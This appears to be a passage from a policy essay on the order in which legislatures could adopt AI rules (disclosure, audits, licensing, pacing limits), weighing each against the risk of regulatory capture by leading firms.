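A legislature can pass some measures early and hold back others, so it doesn't face a single choice between acting now and waiting. When delay itself does no harm, the threshold for w depends only on how K compares with the protection a measure offers. Suppose a disclosure law prevents 20 in losses, and a captured version costs 0.05 a year for 40 years and loses half the protection, so K is 12. Acting early is then better if w exceeds 14 percent. Suppose a licensing law prevents 100 in losses, and a captured version costs 3 a year for 40 years and also loses half the protection, so K is 170. The threshold is then 52 percent. The case for passing the licensing law early is therefore much weaker, even though it offers five times the protection.

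| Order | Measure | What a captured version could do | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure and incident reports | Leave out important information | Easy: few people profit from the rule |
| 2 | Outside audits | Give false assurance, or let approved auditors exclude new ones | Moderate: auditors have a business to defend |
| 3 | Licensing | Keep challengers away from the frontier | Hard: share prices include the value of protection |
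| 4 | Limits on output or the pace of development | Let leading companies slow competition together | Hard, especially with an antitrust exemption |

Disclosure comes first because it places little burden on companies and produces the information needed to write later rules. Winter and Bullock note that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would in practice have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would also protect employees who report dangers. California's new protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

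Winter and Bullock put audits next, once companies have published something for an auditor to check. Early audits should focus on whether a company told the truth and followed its own plan. If the auditors do poor work or depend on their clients, an audit can be worse than none, because audits mainly provide assurance, and that assurance may be unfounded.

Licensing should come later, but legislators could first pass what Winter and Bullock call an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a stated event occurs, such as a model demonstrating a particular dangerous ability. This would secure the power to regulate while legislation is still possible, without giving incumbents a license to defend in the meantime. Companies would have a strong interest in arguing that the event had not occurred, so someone independent of them would have to decide.

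A narrow power to stop particular models is another intermediate step. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the proposal a bad joke. The high threshold has the advantage of making it hard for officials to exclude a challenger on a pretext. But the requirement that the risk be imminent could also prevent them from acting on a test that revealed a serious danger months before anyone was likely to exploit it.

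Limits on the pace of development are the riskiest measure to adopt early, particularly if competitors agree on them under an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for such an exemption a ruse. Even if the companies are sincere, an exemption could long outlast the reason for it, as the truckers' did. But pacing limits may also be the most urgent measure. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving their successors, a limit adopted after that could come too late to matter. A legislature persuaded by this argument would do better to set the limit itself, for a fixed period, than to let the leading developers negotiate one.
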